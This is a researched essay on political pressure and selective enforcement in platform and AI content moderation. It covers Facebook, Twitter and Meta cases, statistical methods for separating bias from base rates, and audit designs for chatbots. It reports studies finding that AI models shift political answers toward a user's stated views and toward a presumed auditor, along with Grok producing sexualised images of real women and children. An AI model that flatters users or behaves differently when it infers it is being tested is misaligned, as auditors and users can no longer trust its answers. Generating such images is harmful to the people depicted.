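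Facebook relied on outside fact-checkers to rate posts, and if they rated a post false, the page that published it could get a strike. According to NBC Bay Area, two strikes within 90 days made the page a "repeat offender", which could reduce its reach and temporarily bar it from advertising. A publisher who disagreed was supposed to appeal to the fact-checker. But Facebook also gave large pages and big advertisers a partner manager, an employee who looked after the account, and staff who worked with these partners could mark a complaint as an "escalation" for senior leadership to settle, often within 24 hours.

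A senior engineer collected examples of conservative pages using this second route, and a colleague repeated them on an internal forum. BuzzFeed News (2020) saw the posts. In one example, someone marked a complaint about Breitbart, a right-wing news site, as urgent, and by the end of the day all the misinformation strikes against its page and website were gone, with no explanation. A partner manager for PragerU, which makes conservative videos, spent two weeks trying to keep it from becoming a repeat offender, citing "partner sensitivity" and pointing out that PragerU bought a lot of advertising.

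The commentators Diamond and Silk first appealed a fact-check of one of their posts through the proper process, and the fact-checker softened its rating from false to partly false. Their partner manager then argued that the post was opinion and warned that the pair had not hesitated to complain publicly about "alleged conservative bias on Facebook". Someone identified only as "Policy/Leadership" deleted the strike for that post and an earlier strike. The fact-checker's label stayed on the post, so the rule still seemed to outsiders to be working.

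Kaplan himself flagged PolitiFact's rating of a post by the activist Charlie Kirk for urgent attention. Facebook staff called the fact-checker to ask about the rating, and PolitiFact kept it.

At a staff meeting soon afterwards, Zuckerberg defended keeping Breitbart in Facebook's paid news section on the grounds that it had only one strike in the previous 90 days. If any of the erased strikes fell in that period, Breitbart met that standard because someone had altered its record.

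Facebook replied that fact-checkers decide the ratings, but the company decides what penalty, if any, a rating warrants. Waiving a penalty was within its rules, so the dispute is over who benefited. One employee wrote that policy staff had intervened "on behalf of *exclusively* right-wing publishers". Techdirt's *Yes, Facebook Treats Trump Fans Differently* (2020) argued that the evidence contradicted the usual complaint that Facebook suppressed conservatives.

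The individual cases are well supported, but the evidence for a pattern is weak. The engineer was looking for favours to conservatives, and nobody has published a count of how many left-leaning pages asked for the same help. Mark Provost, who ran large progressive pages, said that his partner manager took ten days to answer, but that is one account. A journalist at one of the fact-checkers said that the publishers who skipped the appeal and rang Facebook directly were mostly on the right. Facebook may therefore have been rewarding whoever complained loudest, which would still be selective enforcement. Facebook restricted access to the engineer's examples, which made outside checking harder. It also fired him, saying he had broken company rules. A spokesman later told BuzzFeed News that linking the dismissal to his research was a "false characterization".

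In 2021 the *Washington Post* reported a similar account from another former employee, which Nieman Lab (2021) excerpts. Kaplan's team had defended a "white list" that exempted Breitbart and other publishers from the rules on false news. When somebody on a video call objected, Kaplan reportedly asked whether they wanted to start a fight with Steve Bannon, Breitbart's former chairman. Kaplan denied that such a list ever existed.

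### Ruling-party politicians in India

In August 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Facebook's safety staff had wanted to ban T. Raja Singh, a state legislator from India's ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). He had said Rohingya Muslim immigrants should be shot, and staff had concluded he qualified for the company's list of dangerous individuals. Ankhi Das, Facebook's top public policy executive in India, opposed the ban. According to current and former employees, she told staff that punishing BJP politicians would hurt the company's business in India, its largest market by number of users.

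Facebook confirmed that Das had warned about the political fallout but denied that this was the only reason Singh had kept his account. It banned him in early September, less than three weeks after the article appeared. Facebook announced no new offence by Singh to explain the change, though the timing doesn't prove that Das's objection had protected him. Two days before the ban, India's technology minister wrote to Zuckerberg alleging the opposite bias, accusing Facebook's Indian staff of working against people with right-of-centre views.

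A second Indian case involved cross-check directly. *Facebook whistleblower* (Ortutay, 2021) profiles Sophie Zhang, a data scientist who posted a 7,800-word memo on political manipulation when Facebook fired her in 2020. Zhang later told the *Guardian* that she had found four networks of fake accounts promoting Indian politicians, two for the BJP and two for the opposition Congress party. Staff acted against three of them. They held off on the fourth, which promoted a BJP member of parliament, after noticing that cross-check listed one of its accounts as a government partner. Zhang said she asked for a decision for months and never got one. Facebook disputed her version, but she had the internal messages.

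### The White House and COVID-19 posts

The best-documented pressure came from Joe Biden's White House in 2021. *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024), a report by the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff, prints emails that the committee subpoenaed from Facebook, YouTube and Amazon.

On 8 February 2021, less than three weeks after Biden took office, Facebook began removing claims that the COVID-19 virus was man-made. An employee later told Zuckerberg that the company did this because of "public pressure and tense conversations with the new Administration". The committee's summary leaves out the words "public pressure" and does not identify any official who asked for those particular posts to be removed. Officials had told Facebook to "do more", and the company had guessed at what would satisfy them. When Facebook dropped the ban in May, Zuckerberg wrote that compromising its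 standards under pressure from an administration "in either direction" often led to regret. A trust and safety employee forwarded his message to colleagues, hoping it would help them resist other departments.

In April, Andy Slavitt, a White House adviser on the pandemic, spent an hour on the phone with Nick Clegg, who ran Facebook's global affairs. Slavitt was outraged that Facebook had not removed a joke comparing the vaccines to asbestos. Clegg told him that removing it would seriously infringe on free expression. Facebook left the post up, but staff drafted a memo asking Zuckerberg whether to reduce the reach of similar posts by 25%, reduce it by half or more, or remove the posts.

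Facebook also refused to remove a video by the television host Tucker Carlson, saying it broke no rule. But it had halved the video's distribution for seven days while waiting for a fact-check that never came, and it continued to limit distribution to some extent afterwards. Demoting a post let Facebook give officials part of what they wanted without accusing anyone of a violation, and the author was unlikely to notice. An AI provider could do something similar by lowering the threshold at which a classifier is triggered.

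The pressure peaked in July, when the Surgeon General published an advisory on health misinformation and, the next day, Biden said that companies like Facebook were "killing people". Staff wrote Clegg a memo on the gap between what the White House seemed to want removed, including jokes and true statements about side effects, and what Facebook was willing to remove. The content policy team advised against narrowing the gap. Clegg agreed that Zuckerberg would never accept removing humour, but wrote that holding firm would mean growing hostility and that Facebook had "bigger fish" to fry with the administration. The committee, citing its interview with Clegg, says these included data flows.

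Twelve days after the memo, an employee asked colleagues for urgent help because the company's leadership wanted more aggressive options. She attributed this to continued criticism "from the US administration". Facebook adopted four new measures that month, aimed largely at a dozen anti-vaccine activists. A British campaign group had blamed these activists for 73% of anti-vaccine content on Facebook, and the White House had repeated a similar figure. On 18 August, Facebook publicly rejected the group's claim and said the activists accounted for about 0.05% of all views of vaccine posts. Two days later, Clegg wrote to the Surgeon General about the stronger action the company was taking against them.

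Amazon and YouTube also yielded to pressure. Amazon stopped promoting anti-vaccine books a week after the White House first complained, and an employee wrote that "criticism from the Biden people" was the reason. YouTube sent the White House a draft of its new vaccine rule and asked for comments before adopting it.

These emails are good evidence of motive, because employees wrote them at the time and for each other. But the committee's majority chose which ones to print, and it gave too little weight to the refusals in its own documents when it concluded that the campaign "largely succeeded". Facebook kept the joke, the Carlson video and most of the true statements. Officials' threats were also vague. Slavitt came closest to a clear one in March, when he wrote that the White House was "considering our options".

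In August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to Jim Jordan, the committee's Republican chairman, that the administration had "repeatedly pressured" his teams. According to Bloomberg Government's *Zuckerberg Says White House ‘Pressured’ Meta to Pull Covid Posts* (2024), he called the pressure wrong and regretted giving in, but accepted that Meta had made the decisions. Mace (2024), a Republican congresswoman, quickly quoted him in a letter urging the White House to stop any such pressure. Zuckerberg's letter adds little to the emails, and he had his own reasons to write it. Jordan's committee had threatened to hold him in contempt of Congress, and the election was ten weeks away.

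### The Twitter Files

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. That December, he began letting a few journalists he had chosen, including Matt Taibbi and Bari Weiss, publish extracts from the company's internal messages, which became known as the Twitter Files.

Their first subject was a *New York Post* story from October 2020, based on files from a laptop that had belonged to Biden's son Hunter. Twitter had blocked links to the story under its rule against hacked material, although some employees doubted that the rule applied. Senior executives made the decision, apparently without the chief executive, Jack Dorsey. The company changed the rule within two days, and Dorsey later called the block a mistake.

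Taibbi wrote that he had seen no evidence of government involvement in that decision. In the House Judiciary Committee's *Election Interference* (2024), Republicans make the narrower charge that the FBI had prepared the platforms to disbelieve a true story. The bureau already had the laptop when it warned companies to expect leaks of hacked material before the election. When Facebook asked about the laptop story on the day it came out, an FBI official declined to comment, according to a court finding quoted in the Missouri Attorney General's *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory*. The Supreme Court doubted many of that judge's findings, but an FBI agent had described this exchange under oath. The FBI may have misled the companies by its silence, but nobody has produced a request from it to suppress the story.

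Weiss published screenshots of labels that Twitter had put on accounts. Some limited how widely conservative commentators' posts could spread, without the commentators' knowledge. Another, on Libs of TikTok, required staff to consult a senior group before taking any action on that account, a protection much like cross-check. The account had this protection while its owner was complaining of persecution.

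Both parties sent Twitter requests, and Taibbi reported that the company honoured some from the Trump White House and some from the Biden campaign. Anika Navaroli, a former member of Twitter's safety staff, told Congress in 2023 that the Trump White House had asked Twitter to delete a celebrity's insult to the president. Twitter left it up. She also described how Twitter handled a 2019 post in which Trump told four congresswomen to "go back" to the countries they came from. Twitter's guidance for moderators listed nearly the same phrase as an example of abuse. Her team judged the post a violation, but a senior executive overruled the team, and soon afterwards the phrase disappeared from the guidance.

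Musk presented the Twitter Files as proof of government censorship. Critics objected that he had picked the journalists and never released the full documents, so nobody could check what the extracts left out. In 2023 Trump tried to use the Files to reopen a lawsuit against Twitter, and the company's own lawyers told the court that they showed no government coercion.

### Meta's new rules and the payments to Trump

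On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump's second inauguration, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct, allowing users, for example, to call gay or transgender people mentally ill. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* reports that Meta also announced it would move moderation teams from California to Texas to counter perceptions of liberal bias, although it already had moderators in Texas. Kaplan, who had replaced Clegg a week earlier, explained the changes on *Fox and Friends*, a programme that Trump watches.

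Republicans had for years demanded many of the changes Meta made in January 2025. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, whom Trump was about to name chair of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to Meta and three other companies attacking their work with fact-checkers and reminding them of their legal immunity under Section 230. Zuckerberg decided on the changes with a small circle of executives. In April 2025 the Oversight Board complained that Meta had acted "hastily" and outside its regular procedure.

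Once Meta had no American fact-checkers, their ratings could no longer lead to strikes, so partner managers no longer had to get strikes removed. The leniency Breitbart had received as a favour now applied to everyone. Dropping a rule for everyone ends selective enforcement, but it also makes political pressure harder to prove, because staff no longer have to break the rule to satisfy a politician.

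Meta also paid Trump $25 million that January to settle a lawsuit over its suspension of his accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. X, as Musk had renamed Twitter, paid about $10 million in February, and YouTube paid $24.5 million in September. As private firms, all three companies had a strong defence, and a judge had already dismissed the case against Twitter. Trump had been back on all three platforms since early 2023, so he did not need the settlements to regain access.

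Trump's suits had been pending for more than three years, and the companies settled only after he won the election. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that he raised the case against Meta with Zuckerberg over dinner that November and indicated that it stood in the way of better relations. A company may also settle a weak claim to save legal costs, and $25 million was less than four hours' profit for Meta in 2024. The payments are public record, but the evidence of motive consists of the timing and the newspaper's unnamed sources.

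### Other explanations

Some of these decisions would have happened without any politics. Meta told the Oversight Board that cross-check helped it manage relations with business partners, and the Board concluded that commercial concerns had shaped the programme more than human rights had. Outsiders can easily mistake a commercial decision for a partisan one, as a 2018 change to Facebook's news feed shows. Breitbart's traffic fell by 46% in the first half of that year, and Republican leaders met Facebook executives, including Kaplan, to complain. But *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that Topix, a site of local forums, lost 53%. Internal memos gave falling user engagement as a reason for the change. Zuckerberg later resisted a fix that would have limited angry and false posts, because he feared it would reduce engagement.

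Commercial interest is less useful as a rival explanation when officials control the revenue. Das reportedly argued from business prospects, which depended on the BJP. A better question is whether the company would have made the same decision if the officials had not cared. Facebook probably would not have adopted its August 2021 measures in that case. The spread of the Delta variant gave it a genuine reason to act, but the employee who asked for options cited the administration's criticism.

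An owner's opinions can also override the rules. In 2019 Facebook's staff recommended banning the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones along with any post that praised him. In an account summarised by Business Insider, former employees said Zuckerberg chose a milder ban because he did not personally consider Jones a hate figure. Musk's restoration of banned accounts at Twitter can also be explained without outside pressure.

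Zuckerberg defended broad free expression in a 2019 speech and expressed the same view in his 2021 emails. The 2021 vaccine measures went against that view, while the January 2025 rules brought Meta closer to it. The 2021 emails are therefore better evidence that pressure changed a decision than the 2025 announcement is, even though the announcement looked more like a surrender.

Companies also correct bad rules. Facebook had good grounds to stop removing the lab-leak claim, which scientists were by then debating openly, and it said so. Yet it announced the change on 26 May 2021, the same day that Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to investigate whether the virus had come from a laboratory. Meta justified its 2025 changes with an estimate, which outsiders could in principle check, that one or two of every ten posts it removed might have been mistakes. A high error rate is a good reason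 to remove fewer posts, but it does not explain why Meta made the changes before the inauguration.

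## How to tell biased enforcement from unequal results

Facebook's internal messages recorded who asked for a favour and who granted it. People outside a company seldom see such records. They see that one side loses more accounts than the other, and each party explains the gap differently. In the vice-presidential debate of October 2024, JD Vance complained that technology companies were "silencing their fellow citizens". The libertarian magazine Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* points out that he assumed a double standard. In July 2025 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator, wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies that platforms penalise conservatives more often because conservatives share more misinformation, not because of bias (Senator Markey's office, 2025).

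Vance needed evidence that platforms treat like cases differently, and Markey needed evidence that they don't. A gap in sanctions is neither.

### Why sanction counts prove nothing alone

Suppose an AI provider has two groups of users, A and B, with 100,000 accounts each. The numbers here are invented. In group A, 2% of accounts break a certain rule, compared with 1% in group B. The provider runs the same detector on both groups. It catches 80% of the accounts that break the rule and wrongly flags 0.5% of those that don't, and staff sanction every flagged account.

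Group A has 2,000 violators, and the detector catches 1,600 of them. It also flags 490 of the group's 98,000 innocent accounts, which makes 2,090 sanctions. In group B, it catches 800 violators and flags 495 innocent accounts, which makes 1,295. Group A receives about 60% more sanctions, although nobody at the company looked at which group an account belonged to.

Group A's leaders now accuse the company of bias, and the company loosens the detector for group A only. The detector then catches 55% of A's violators and wrongly flags 0.2% of A's other users.

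| | Violators sanctioned | Violators missed | Innocent accounts sanctioned | Total sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, same detector | 1,600 | 400 | 490 | 2,090 |
| Group B, same detector | 800 | 200 | 495 | 1,295 |
| Group A, loosened detector | 1,100 | 900 | 196 | 1,296 |

The company began enforcing selectively when its sanction totals for the two groups became equal, although a chart of those totals would look fair. It now misses 900 violators in A, up from 400. A violator in A has a 45% chance of escaping, against 20% in B, and an innocent user in B is two and a half times as likely as one in A to lose an account by mistake.

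Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, give the two ideas of fairness formal definitions. Write M for the decision to moderate and J for everything that would justify it, such as hate speech. Independence requires equal sanction rates:

P(M | left) = P(M | right)

Separation requires equal rates only among cases with the same justification:

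P(M | left, J) = P(M | right, J)

The original detector passes separation but fails independence. Loosening it makes it pass independence, give or take one account, but it then fails separation. When base rates differ, a company can satisfy both only with a detector that flags violators and innocent accounts equally often, which would be useless. Selective enforcement violates separation, so unequal totals alone are not enough to show it.

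### How pressure changes the decision

A company rarely knows for certain that an account broke a rule, so it has to estimate how likely a violation is and decide how sure it must be before it acts. A simple model shows how politics can affect that decision.

Let p be the probability that the account broke the rule, w the cost of a wrongful sanction, m the cost of a missed violation, and b the political cost of sanctioning that group at all. If the company sanctions the account, it pays b in any case and pays w if the account was innocent, so the expected cost is (1 − p)w + b. If it leaves the account alone, the expected cost is pm. Sanctioning is the cheaper choice when pm ≥ (1 − p)w + b, which rearranges to:

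p ≥ (w + b) / (w + m)

If w = 1 and m = 4, missing a violation is four times as bad as a mistaken ban. With no political cost, the company acts once it is 20% sure of a violation. When the political cost b is 2, it waits until it is 60% sure. When b is 4, it has to be certain, which reviewers almost never are, so enforcement against that group all but ends even though the wording of the usage policy hasn't changed.

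Doubtful cases are the first to escape a ban. At b = 2, the company still bans an account if it is 90% sure of a violation, but not if it is 40% sure. An auditor who tests only flagrant violations will therefore find no difference between the groups.

Pressure can also lower the threshold. If an official wants a group's accounts closed, each sanction earns the company goodwill, so b is negative. At b = −0.5 the threshold falls to 0.1, and the company bans people who are probably innocent.

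An innocent motive can produce the same threshold. If b is zero again but the loss from a wrongful ban is 6 instead of 1, because the account is famous and the mistake would make the news, the threshold is again 0.6. Meta defended its cross-check lists on roughly this ground, and outsiders could not have told whether a company feared embarrassing errors or a politician.

The model treats the company as one decision-maker, but in practice government-affairs staff respond to b and trust and safety staff respond to m. The threshold may therefore depend on which group prevails at the time.

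### Studies of suspensions and removals

Researchers have tried to measure base rates on social media, where posts are public. The best-known study appeared in *Nature* in 2024, and its lead author summarises it in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024). The team randomly selected 9,000 people from 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020. Half had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4 to one.

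The team then checked what the two groups had shared before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. Because many conservatives distrust fact-checkers, the team also took ratings from 970 ordinary Americans, balanced between Republicans and Democrats. The median Trump-hashtag user had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden-hashtag user. Reason notes that the difference persisted when the team used only the Republicans' ratings. The team found similar patterns in seven other datasets, which spanned 2016 to 2023 and 16 countries.

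So a politically neutral Twitter would have suspended more Trump supporters if it penalised people for spreading poor information. Markey's letters cite the study, but his claim is stronger. The researchers didn't know why Twitter had suspended any particular account, and the nine months they studied include the attack on the US Capitol, after which Twitter also enforced rules unrelated to news sites. The gap in suspensions was 4.4-fold and the gap in links was fourfold, but the similarity is probably a coincidence, since suspensions need not rise in proportion to links. Mosleh accepts that the data can't rule out bias by the platforms.

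Jiang and colleagues came closer to comparing similar content. They recorded which of 84,068 comments on 258 political YouTube videos disappeared between January and June 2018. Comments under right-leaning videos disappeared more often, but they also contained more swearing, and the videos attracted more dislikes. The researchers used features such as these to estimate how likely each comment was to sit under a right-leaning video, a technique called propensity scoring. When they compared comments with similar scores, the difference in how often comments disappeared vanished.

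This result depends on which factors belong in J. The researchers counted dislikes as a legitimate reason for heavier moderation, because disliked videos draw more user reports. But if opponents organise to dislike and report one side's videos, matching on dislikes hides the effect of their campaign. Adding enough "justifying" factors can make almost any bias disappear from the results, and leaving out a real one can make unbiased enforcement look biased.

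Similar removal rates can also have different causes. For *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed 909 American social media users about the previous year. Among conservatives, 34% had lost content for reasons they disagreed with, compared with 25% of moderates, and 21% had lost an account, compared with 10%. The share who had lost content was even higher among transgender respondents, at 46%, and Black respondents were more likely than white ones to have lost an account, at 16% compared with 10%.

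The researchers analysed descriptions of removals from 207 people in these three groups. Conservatives had often lost posts that were offensive, false or hateful. Transgender people had often lost posts that moderators labelled as adult although they seemed to follow the rules, and Black people had lost posts about racism. On this account, conservatives' removals mostly reflected a high rate of rule-breaking, while the other two groups' removals mostly reflected moderation errors. The evidence is limited because the researchers couldn't see the removed posts, asked only about removals that people disputed, and relied on respondents' own descriptions to judge whether a post broke the rules. They disclose that they are all politically liberal.

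Research on content moderation does sometimes find bias. Justin Huang and two collaborators studied removals in more than a hundred Reddit communities and concluded that moderators' politics affected which comments they removed. The University of Michigan's *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* describes the effect as feeding echo chambers. These moderators were volunteers running their own forums, though, not paid staff applying a company's rules.

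Even an unbiased rule can hurt one side more than that side's sanction rate suggests. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) mathematically models a platform that removes only toxic posts, regardless of ideology. The removals change what everyone sees, so the ideological minority may write less and find less that it agrees with. The minority still has a grievance against the rule, even though the platform enforced it consistently.

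### Who decides what counts as misinformation

The most serious objection to Mosleh's study is that "misinformation" is a contested word, and if the people who apply it lean left, they will find that the right spreads more of it. Politically balanced panels of raters answer much of this objection, but not all of it, because the raters judged whole sites, and a poor site can publish a true story.

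*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) uses Community Notes instead of raters. Users of X write these notes on posts they think are misleading, and X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The sample contains 218,382 notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024, 60% of them on posts by Republicans. Of the 19,569 notes that reached "helpful" status, 70% were on Republicans' posts, 2.3 times as many as on Democrats'.

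The second stage should filter out partisan pile-ons, and it did remove some. Contributors proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 were rated helpful. Yet the overall gap widened between the two stages, which is hard to explain by an excess of Democratic note-writers. The researchers also tested whether Republicans post more, but Democrats wrote the larger share of a random sample of 474,394 English posts. That sample is mostly everyday conversation, though, and doesn't show how many widely read political posts each side wrote.

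Community Notes is also an imperfect yardstick. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the programme, reports that contributors mark down notes written by political opponents, that accurate notes on polarising subjects such as national elections are less likely to reach "helpful" status, and that a small share of bad raters can keep good notes from appearing. Only 9% of the notes in Renault's sample reached that status. If the rating system blocked accurate notes about Democrats more often than accurate notes about Republicans, the 2.3 would be too high, and nobody has an independent count to check it against. *Request a Note* (2025) also reports that right-leaning accounts draw more notes, but does not settle whether the cause is partisan flagging or a real difference in what people post.

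The size of the gap also depends on the method. Renault and colleagues had to infer each author's party, mainly from the accounts that person followed, and got a ratio of 1.7 with one method, 2.1 with another and 2.3 with a combined method. The gap had the same direction whether the judges were fact-checkers, balanced panels, Republican-only panels or a system that Elon Musk prefers to fact-checkers, so it is probably real for American users in these years. Its size is much less certain, and Mosleh and colleagues warn that the gap may not hold for other periods or for the general public.

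Agreement about the facts wouldn't settle the argument. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, showed 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans false headlines and told them that fact-checkers had found the headlines false. Democrats wanted the headlines removed 69% of the time and Republicans 34%, while 29% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans considered removal censorship. The divide was about the same among respondents who agreed that the headlines were inaccurate. Democrats wanted to remove 64% of the false headlines that favoured their own side and 75% of those that favoured Republicans. Republicans made no such distinction.

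An AI provider that bans false claims about elections has adopted a rule that one party likes better than the other. Enforcing the rule evenly can't make it neutral, and critics who dislike the rule will tend to describe its enforcement as biased.

### Testing AI models with matched prompts

Outsiders can't repeat the Twitter study on an AI company's users, because conversations are private and the base rate is unknown. User complaints are a poor substitute. When the US Federal Trade Commission asked the public about censorship by technology companies, Tech Policy Press' *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform Censorship?* predicted hundreds or thousands of anecdotes, many anonymous, that the agency's staff probably couldn't verify.

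An auditor can avoid the base-rate problem by creating cases that are identical except for their politics. Economists used this method to study hiring by sending employers matching job applications under different names, and employers called back fewer applicants whose names suggested they were Black. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, applied the design to six AI systems. In 7,500 conversations, scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political view in small talk, then asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer.

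Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 took a position on abortion in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Google's Gemma declined to take a position with any user. An auditor who scored refusals as neutral and averaged the scores would have put both systems near the centre and missed that one of them treated users differently. All six systems tested adapted readily to users' opinions about pineapple on pizza, so an inability to adapt doesn't explain their restraint on politics.

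Timoneda counts a balanced summary of both sides as a refusal, so these figures measure willingness to give an opinion, not enforcement of a usage policy. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports how often models declined a question altogether when the prompt included a short biography of the user. Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model, did so more than four times as often for conservative-coded personas, at 13.5% against 3.1%. To test enforcement of a usage policy, an auditor would keep the design and change the request, for example by asking the model to identify anonymous critics of a Republican mayor in one version and of a Democratic mayor in the other.

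These tests need only access to the model and enough money to repeat each prompt many times, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Timoneda used 50 conversations for each combination. If a model refuses about 30% of requests and an auditor runs 50 on each side, chance could produce a gap of up to 18 percentage points. Most such accusations circulate as comparisons of single screenshots, which are almost no evidence of bias.

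The model may also react to the test itself. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models standard political questionnaires and varied only how the person asking described themselves. With no description, all six leaned left. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat changed the answers far less. When asked who was behind a questionnaire with no description, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time, and they usually predicted that this person wanted the Democratic answer. An auditor who sends neat pairs of prompts without describing the asker may therefore be measuring how a model responds to auditors.

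Swapping the parties in a request doesn't always produce a comparable request. A claim that Democrats stole an election and a claim that Republicans did may refer to different events with different evidence, so a model could have a legitimate reason to treat requests to write them differently. Auditors do better with requests whose merits don't depend on the facts, such as writing a fundraising letter.

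Auditors can use matched accounts to test warnings and bans as well as refusals. With the company's permission, an auditor could open pairs of accounts, break a rule in the same way from each and record the penalties. But a company that bends its rules only for prominent users would pass this test. Facebook's partner managers intervened for Breitbart and PragerU, whereas no official would call a company about an auditor's new account, so b in the threshold model is zero for both accounts.

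### Comparing error rates

An auditor needs the company's own records to find favours to real users. Ideally, the auditor would compare how many innocent accounts the company sanctioned in each group and how many violators it missed. Reviewers would judge a random sample of cases afresh, without knowing the accounts' politics or what the company decided.

Each successful appeal reveals a mistake, but comparing the share of each group's sanctions overturned on appeal can wrongly suggest bias. In the invented example, the detector treats both groups identically, yet 23% of A's sanctions are mistakes and 38% of B's are. This is because B has fewer violators, so a larger share of its flagged accounts are innocent. If every wronged user appealed and won, a much larger share of B's sanctions would be overturned, and its leaders could accuse an even-handed company of targeting them. A fair comparison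 is the number of mistakes divided by the number of innocent accounts in each group, which is 0.5% for both.

Appeals also can't be used to detect leniency, since nobody appeals against not being banned. An auditor has to search among accounts the company left alone, where violations are rare. A random sample of 1,000 unsanctioned accounts would have contained about four missed violators before the company loosened the detector for A and about nine afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 41 before and 91 after, which is convincing, but someone would have to read 10,000 users' conversations. Sampling more heavily from accounts that the detector scored just below its threshold would require less reading, and the model predicts that favours will appear there first.

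Large datasets can also make a gap look like strong evidence of bias when the observations aren't independent. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, tested whether TikTok was hiding one side's videos about Donald Trump, immigration enforcement, or Israel and Palestine. They recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos every hour, for 556,946 observations in all. When they treated each observation as independent, they found a gap that chance would produce less than once in 10^140 tries. But the videos came from only 67 accounts, and a video's view count at noon is nearly the same as at one o'clock. The gap disappeared when they compared accounts instead of hourly observations.

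When political labels were assigned to accounts at random, so that no real effect could exist, the hourly method still reported a significant gap 95% of the time. The account-level test could rule out only large effects, so TikTok might still favour one side slightly. Analysts studying an AI provider would make the same mistake if they counted each message, or even each account, as a separate case when one campaign consultant runs 300 accounts and the company made a single decision about all of them.

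Any such audit also requires knowing users' politics. Renault and colleagues could look at whom people followed on X, but chatbot users don't follow accounts. A company could have a model infer each user's politics from their conversations, which Timoneda found all six systems could do fairly well. But this would create a file of political opinions that an official applying pressure might ask for next. An auditor could avoid this by labelling only a small sample and deleting the labels afterwards, or by classifying requests by the side they serve rather than users by their beliefs.

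### Before-and-after comparisons

Selective enforcement caused by pressure should begin or end when the pressure does. An auditor can compare decisions before and after an election, a minister's complaint or a new government contract, and subtract any change in a comparison group that the event shouldn't have affected. The judge in Rosado v. Bondi could make a before-and-after comparison for two decisions, because Apple had accepted the app and Facebook had accepted the group shortly before officials intervened. To do this for a whole service, the auditor needs dated records of individual decisions going back to well before the event.

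The main difficulty is that users change too. In the earlier example, group A's sanctions fell from 2,090 to 1,296 when the company loosened its detector. If the company had changed nothing and half of A's violators had stopped breaking the rule, A would have received 1,295. The published totals of a company that gave in to pressure and a company that did nothing would differ by one account. A change in who uses the service has similar effects. The share of Republicans among people posting on X rose considerably after Musk bought it, according to Renault and colleagues.

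The timing of a change can also mislead. Meta loosened its rules two weeks before Trump's second inauguration, so a study that started its "after" period on inauguration day would have included the first two weeks of the new rules in its "before" period. AI companies also replace their models every few months for reasons unrelated to politics, so some update will fall close to almost any event.

An auditor can remove the effect of changing users by running the same test cases through each version of a system. Timoneda ran the same script about abortion on two models from Musk's company xAI, Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. When pressed to answer, Grok 3 mostly agreed with users on either side, while Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives but no longer with liberals. With refusals scored as neutral, the average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72 on a ten-point scale, so a simple bias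 score would have shown little of this change.

The comparison shows that xAI's product changed in a direction that fits Musk's public statements, but it can't show whether the change came from an instruction or was a side effect of training. The comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved the earlier conversations, since Grok 3 is no longer available to test. An auditor who starts collecting data only after a scandal will have nothing to compare it with unless the company has kept its old models, its detector settings and a sample of past cases.

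## Pressure over what AI models may produce

A company can change what its model writes for every user at once by altering the model's training or its system prompt, the instructions it receives before every conversation. An official who dislikes the model's answers therefore needs to influence only that company.

Officials may demand that a company stop unlawful harm, such as the creation of sexual images of children, and governments are right to insist on that whoever owns the company. They may also object to a viewpoint, such as how a chatbot describes a president, and in the United States the First Amendment leaves them very little power over that. Several of the best-known disputes involve both.

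### Grok's sexual images

In late December 2025, after X added an image-editing feature, people on the site began asking Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, to undress strangers in photographs. Grok produced sexualised images of real women and children. Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app* (2026) reports that on 9 January 2026 three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Edward Markey, wrote to Apple and Google asking them to remove X and Grok from their app stores until X dealt with the violations.

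The senators belonged to the minority party and could not order Apple and Google to act. According to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, they relied on the stores' own rules against such content and warned that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claims "in public and in court" that their stores are safer than direct downloads. Apple and Google use that claim to defend their control over apps, so the warning had some commercial weight. The senators also pointed out that the companies had quickly removed apps that let people report immigration agents after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security.

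X first limited image generation in replies for non-paying users, but *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026) notes that paying subscribers still had the tools. On 14 January X said it had stopped all users from using Grok to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Little of this change can be attributed to the senators, because European and British regulators were moving towards investigations in the same week, according to CyberScoop.

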